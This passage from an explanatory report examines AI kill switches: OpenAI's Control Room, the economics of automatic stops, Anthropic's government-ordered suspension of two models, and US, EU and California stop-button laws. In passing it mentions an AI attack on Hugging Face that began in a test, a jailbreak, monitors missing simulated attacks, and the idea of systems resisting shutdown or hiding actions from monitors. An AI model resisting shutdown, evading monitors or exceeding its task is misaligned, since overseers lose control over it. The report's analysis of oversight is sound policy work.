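OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after the September incident and resumed it on 1 October. On 9 November it announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs.

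ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes how Control Room stops a job. Each job registers with Control Room and receives an identification number. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. If a person or a monitoring system has stopped the job, Control Room blocks the request and the model produces nothing more for it. The job's own code keeps running and can send more requests, but Control Room blocks those too. As with CrowdStrike's gateway, a script that the model has already started could still run to the end.

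A stop takes up to 35 seconds because the software reuses recent permissions instead of checking every request. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero, but in September that would have saved at most 35 seconds out of two and a half hours. Connecting the kill switch to the monitoring system matters much more. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*, that system may now stop a job automatically, depending on the problem's severity. For those alerts, people check after the stop instead of before it.

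If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests to the models until it recovers. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this already applied to research on the most advanced models and would soon cover the rest. A research laboratory can probably tolerate such an interruption, but a company using the same design for payments would need a fallback. Without one, a single fault in the control system could halt every payment, much as a faulty quota check at Google Cloud blocked customers' requests.

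### Waiting for a person or stopping at once

Any business with an automatic alarm faces the same choice as OpenAI. It can let the process continue while somebody checks the alarm, or stop the process first and check afterwards. Which is cheaper depends on four quantities:

- p, the chance that the alarm is true
- r, the harm per minute if it is
- T, the minutes needed to check
- K, the cost of a needless stop

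If the company waits, it loses r × T when the alarm is true and nothing when it is false, so waiting costs p × r × T on average. If it stops at once, it loses K when the alarm is false, so stopping costs (1 − p) × K on average. A stop also interrupts good work when the alarm is true, but the company would have to stop the process after the check anyway. Stopping at once is therefore cheaper when:

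p × r × T > (1 − p) × K

In the table, one alarm in five is true (p = 0.2).

| Harm per minute | Checking time | Cost of a needless stop | Average cost of waiting | Average cost of stopping at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 30 minutes | $20,000 | $30,000 | $16,000 |
| $2,000 | 30 minutes | $20,000 | $12,000 | $16,000 |
| $5,000 | 10 minutes | $20,000 | $10,000 | $16,000 |
| $2,000 | 3 hours | $20,000 | $72,000 | $16,000 |
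| $2,000 | 30 minutes | $5,000 | $12,000 | $4,000 |

If a check takes 30 minutes and a needless stop costs $20,000, waiting for the check and stopping immediately cost the same when losses run at about $2,670 a minute. If the check takes ten minutes, waiting is cheaper even at $5,000 a minute. But if the person on call sleeps through the page for three hours, waiting becomes very expensive even at $2,000 a minute. This risk supports OpenAI's plan to end a test when nobody responds.

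Control Room, in the last row, can stop one job and leave the others running, which should make a false alarm less disruptive than halting a whole research programme. A pause also interrupts far less work while a new system is being tried on a small scale than after a public release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to a model that only a limited group of its own staff was using, added monitoring, and then restored limited access.

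### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats harm as a steady loss of money, but some harm is sudden and permanent. Suppose that, if the alarm is true, there is a 5% chance that the process will destroy records worth $1 million during the 30-minute check. This adds $10,000 to the average cost of waiting, bringing it to $22,000 in the $2,000-a-minute case, so stopping at once is cheaper. If the possible harm is an injury or a leak of private data, the company may not be able to price it sensibly and should stop the process before checking.

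A company that counts only its own losses will wait too long to stop a system, because some of the harm may also fall on other people. In July, a needless stop would have delayed OpenAI's research, while much of the harm from continuing fell on Hugging Face.

A company can often do little more than guess how likely an alarm is to be real. If one of its five past alarms was real, its best estimate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 70%. In the $2,000-a-minute case with a 30-minute check, stopping at once becomes cheaper above 25%, so five alarms are far too few to show which choice is cheaper. OpenAI's rule avoids the need for an estimate by requiring a pause unless staff can show that the alarm is false. That suits dangerous research, but an ordinary business would pause a lot of good work over alarms that are merely hard to disprove.

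The formula also assumes that whoever checks the alarm judges it correctly. OpenAI's staff misjudged an alarm on 27 June. An automatic stop does not remove this risk, because somebody still has to decide when to restart. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July after repairs it believed were sufficient, and the attack on Hugging Face began four days later. Whoever approves a restart should therefore have to show what caused the alarm and why it will not happen again.

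None of this helps if the monitor fails to flag a problem. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its own monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks. It caught eight every time and missed 20 every time. The attacks were designed to be hard to detect, so the results don't measure how often a monitor would miss an ordinary ordering error, but they do show why a company with an automatic stop still needs hard limits.

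### Needless stops and alarm fatigue

When one alarm in five is true, four out of five automatic stops are unnecessary. Staff may accept this for a month or two and then start to ignore the alarms or switch off the system, even if it saves money overall. People often respond more slowly or less carefully after many false alarms, which is known as alarm fatigue.

Suppose a company has ten alarms a month, eight of them false, and a real fault costs $5,000 a minute. Waiting 30 minutes for a person to check each alarm costs $300,000 a month, while stopping at once costs $160,000. The automatic stop saves $140,000 a month, but staff mostly notice the eight unnecessary interruptions. If they switch it off and the next real fault runs for ten hours overnight, the company loses $3 million, or about 21 months of savings.

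Citigroup's mistaken $444 billion order is the best evidence of this among the cases described so far, because the trader and the monitoring desk each failed to act on hundreds of warnings. Citigroup had loosened its price-move control in March 2020, which probably spared staff some interruptions at the time but left them with a weaker control two years later.

Other missed warnings had different causes. Knight Capital had not designed its warning emails as alerts, and OpenAI's staff investigated the June alarm but misjudged it. Fewer false alarms would not have solved either problem. None of these cases measures how quickly people become less attentive as false alarms accumulate.

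OpenAI's August account of its monitors gives their computing cost but no false-alarm rate, so outsiders cannot judge how much work false alarms create for responders. Each pause also delays expensive research, which gives staff a reason to call a doubtful alarm false. Someone outside the interrupted team should review those decisions and decide whether to allow any change that makes the alarm less sensitive.

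A company can also reduce needless stops by reserving automatic ones for fast or irreversible harm. OpenAI plans different responses for different levels of severity, and an ordinary business can do the same with much simpler rules. If an agent starts paying old invoices again at $2,000 a minute, at least the suspect payments should stop automatically and at once. The drinks maker's example system orders only once a day, so if an alarm sounds just after the morning order, a clerk has almost 24 hours to count the cans before the next one.

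## Stops imposed by law or by the model's supplier

OpenAI built Control Room to stop its own research jobs. A company that supplies AI models can also stop its customers' work, and a government can force it to do so. On the evening of Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic cut off every customer's access to its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Any business running a payment agent on either model lost that agent that night, even if the agent had never made a mistake.

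### Who switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time telling the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a Lawfare analysis, quotes Anthropic's description of the letter. A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

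Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users after a US order because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals. The order did not require a general shutdown (CADE Project, *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, 2026).

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which requires a company to get an export licence from the moment it receives the letter, without public consultation. Rozenshtein calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. It is unclear whether the law covers this use. According to the Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt.

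The letter was to stay in force until Commerce revised or withdrew it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. Customers therefore could not tell whether to wait a few days or rebuild their systems. On 30 June Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted the controls and that Anthropic would begin restoring access the next day (quoted in Willison, 2026). Customers had by then been without the models for at least 18 days, including 12 weekdays. Anthropic's other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

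The two sides disagree about why this happened. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a jailbreak, a way of bypassing a model's safeguards, in Fable 5. The partner was reportedly Amazon. He said the jailbreak could help someone get a cyber weapon working, and that Anthropic refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor software vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other companies' public models could also find. The risk consultancy RANE (2026) gives a third version, in which the jailbreak opened access to Mythos 5 and the White House worried about China using it.

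The public evidence doesn't show whether Anthropic or Sacks is right. The suspension did little for security if other models could find the same vulnerabilities, as Anthropic says, because an attacker could have used one of those models instead. If Sacks is right, the suspension was worth considerable disruption, although it could not take back answers the models had already given.

### Keeping a business running without its model

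A company might receive 600 invoices each working day and pay them with an agent that can handle up to 1,000. If the supplier withdraws the agent's model for 12 working days and two clerks take over, each processing 100 invoices a day, the backlog grows by 400 a day and reaches 4,800. When the agent returns, it can clear 400 invoices from the backlog each day on top of the new ones, so catching up takes another 12 working days.

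A second model would prevent this even if it were noticeably worse than the first. If it could handle 90% of the invoices and pass the rest to the clerks, the clerks would have 60 a day to deal with, well within their capacity. It must recognise the invoices it can't handle, though, and the company should test this beforehand by running both models on the same old invoices. The company's hard limits on payments should be enforced outside both models, so they still apply after the switch.

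In June, an older model from the same supplier would have been an adequate fallback. It would not help if an order covered all of the supplier's models or if the supplier had an outage. A fallback model from another company protects against both, unless the business reaches the two models through the same cloud provider. Google Cloud's 2025 outage affected OpenAI and Anthropic on the same day.

The clerks are still necessary in case neither model works. They need their own bank logins. They can pay only a third of the invoices that arrive, so they also need a list of invoices, sorted by due date, that can be produced without the agent.

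Unfinished work is the easiest part to overlook. As with any abrupt stop, a payment may have been sent but not recorded, and a clerk or the second model could pay it again. To prevent this, the payment software can save a unique reference for each payment before sending it, and the bank's system can refuse a second payment with the same reference. Staff can safely send payments that never left the company, but they should check with the bank before resending any that left without a confirmation.

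A similar danger arises when the supplier restores access. On 1 July, an agent that had been waiting since 12 June could have resumed old tasks that the clerks had already finished. As with a machine's emergency stop, the agent should stay stopped after access returns until somebody has cleared its queue.

### The EU's stop-button rule

Trading firms in the European Union already have to be able to cancel all their orders at once. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act extends a broader duty of human oversight to other fields. Companies that build "high-risk" AI systems must design them so that human overseers can press a stop button, or use a similar procedure, to bring the system to a halt "in a safe state".

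Those last words rule out some simple switches. If somebody terminates a loan-decision program halfway through an application, the applicant may end up rejected even though nothing was decided. A safe halt would mark the application as undecided and pass it to an employee. The Act also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which addresses the hesitation over who may press the button.

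Ordinary stock ordering is not high-risk under the Act. Annex III lists eight high-risk areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and some insurance, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A system that decides how many cans to produce fits none of them. Other software in the same warehouse might still be high-risk. A program that assigns tasks to workers according to their individual behaviour falls under employment, and an AI safety component in a canning machine could qualify under separate rules for regulated products.

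These duties have not started yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Software sellers' web pages that still give August 2026 as the deadline are out of date. Even once the duties apply, Article 14 will not require a drinks maker to build a stop into its ordering system.

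### The AI Kill Switch Act

The main American proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), concerns the companies that supply large models. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The details here come from a copy of the bill dated ten days earlier (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026).

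The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. It applies to a company that operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one, offers it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It would not apply to a manufacturer that uses a large model only to order its own supplies, but it probably would apply to the model's supplier. The Department of Homeland Security could change these definitions every year.

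Covered companies would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- shut the system down

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu says the bill would require companies to be able to "throttle" (slow down) their systems, and Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* says they would also have to be able to disable single capabilities. Under the July text of the bill, the department only has to consider requiring such measures, along with moving customers to a backup system or an earlier version of the model.

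The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the cyber security agency CISA, could order any of the four actions after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to carry out the order, because the government would not have a switch of its own. The company would also have to preserve the model and its records, tell users as far as is practical, and confirm that it had complied. A company that defied an order could pay up to $20 million a day.

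The secretary could act only after a "covered incident". One kind is unintended behaviour by the AI that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Others require no minimum damage and include a system interfering with an order to shut it down, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. The last of these is very broad. Read literally, it might include an agent on a covered model that started deleting a customer's emails when she had asked only for suggestions. The secretary's order would have to be proportionate to the incident.

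The bill is also surprisingly narrow, since it excludes incidents in structured testing and applies only to companies that offer the system to others. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that the attack on Hugging Face began in a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill therefore might not apply to the incident that lawmakers cite in its favour. It probably would not have applied to Fable 5 either, since that dispute was about what people could make the model do. Commerce could keep using export controls for such cases.

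A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider and would get an answer within five days. It would have to obey the order in the meantime. It could also go to a federal appeals court. The bill gives no such right to the company's customers.

### The Senate bill and California's recommendations

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed a simpler law. His AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to include a kill switch, but the company would decide whether to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it and proposed a committee to study the risks instead, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy could still try the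 normal route through a committee and a vote.

Two days later California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which asked state agencies to report by 16 November on whether several changes to the law were feasible. These included a kill switch for the most advanced models that independent experts would keep testing. Many people took the order for a kill-switch mandate, but it only asks for advice. In 2024 Newsom had vetoed a bill that would have required such a switch, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

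In their report, the agencies recommend more than they were asked to consider. Under their proposal, state officials could order an immediate shutdown with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the shutdown order would take effect before any court reviewed it, though the developer could ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and withdraw the order once the danger had passed. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the recommendations would also require large developers to demonstrate that they can shut their models down and to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

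None of these proposals was law at the start of December 2026.

| Proposal | Who could order a stop | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | The Secretary of Homeland Security | In a House committee since July |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company itself | Blocked from fast passage on 16 September |
| California's recommendations | State officials | Not binding; the governor has drafted a bill |

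Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before the current session ends in early January. If it doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it. His party will then control both chambers, and he will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House, but a Republican president could veto the bill. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

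California may move faster. *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* (Saxena) reports that Newsom wants legislators, who return on 7 December, to pass his bill before he leaves office. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised quick action in January if they run out of time (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

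### The case for a legal power to stop a model, and its cost

Lieu's argument for his bill applies directly to business processes. In a press release to CFO Dive in July, he said that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions such as financial transactions. The advocacy group ARI supports the bill as a way to keep people in control (MacKenzie, *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*). Another supporter, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, argues that brakes let cars go faster, and CrowdStrike makes a similar argument for its switch.

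The best evidence for requiring companies to be able to stop their models is OpenAI's shutdown of its own agents in July, which took days and missed one version of the model. A company that had to prove this ability every year would probably have found the weakness in a drill. Having the ability also has almost no effect on customers until somebody uses it.

The power to order a stop is harder to defend, because one model may serve thousands of businesses that have done nothing wrong. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Most wouldn't have to under Lieu's bill, because their software earns far less than $500 million a year. But if the software runs on a covered model, an order to shut down that model would stop the software too.

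The cost to customers could easily exceed the harm that led to the order. If 10,000 businesses use a model and each loses $5,000 a day without it, a full shutdown costs them $50 million a day. After two days they have lost $100 million, the bill's threshold for a covered incident. A stop as long as the one in June would cost them $900 million. If the dangerous activity comes from 20 accounts, suspending only those accounts would cost $100,000 a day, assuming each loses as much as the other businesses.

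Both Lieu's bill and the California report allow for this. The bill requires a proportionate response, and the department must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. But a supplier can suspend 20 accounts only if it can identify them. In June, Anthropic received an order about some of its users and had to cut off all its users. A law that required suppliers to have and test selective stops would help ordinary businesses more than one that required only a full shutdown.

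Slowing a model down is another way to limit the harm to customers. At half speed, the payment agent in the earlier example could still process 500 invoices a day, and the two clerks could handle the other 100, leaving no backlog. But a model that is breaking into other companies' computers can do serious damage even at half speed. Officials would have to stop it completely, and moving customers to an older version would be the best way to limit the harm to them.
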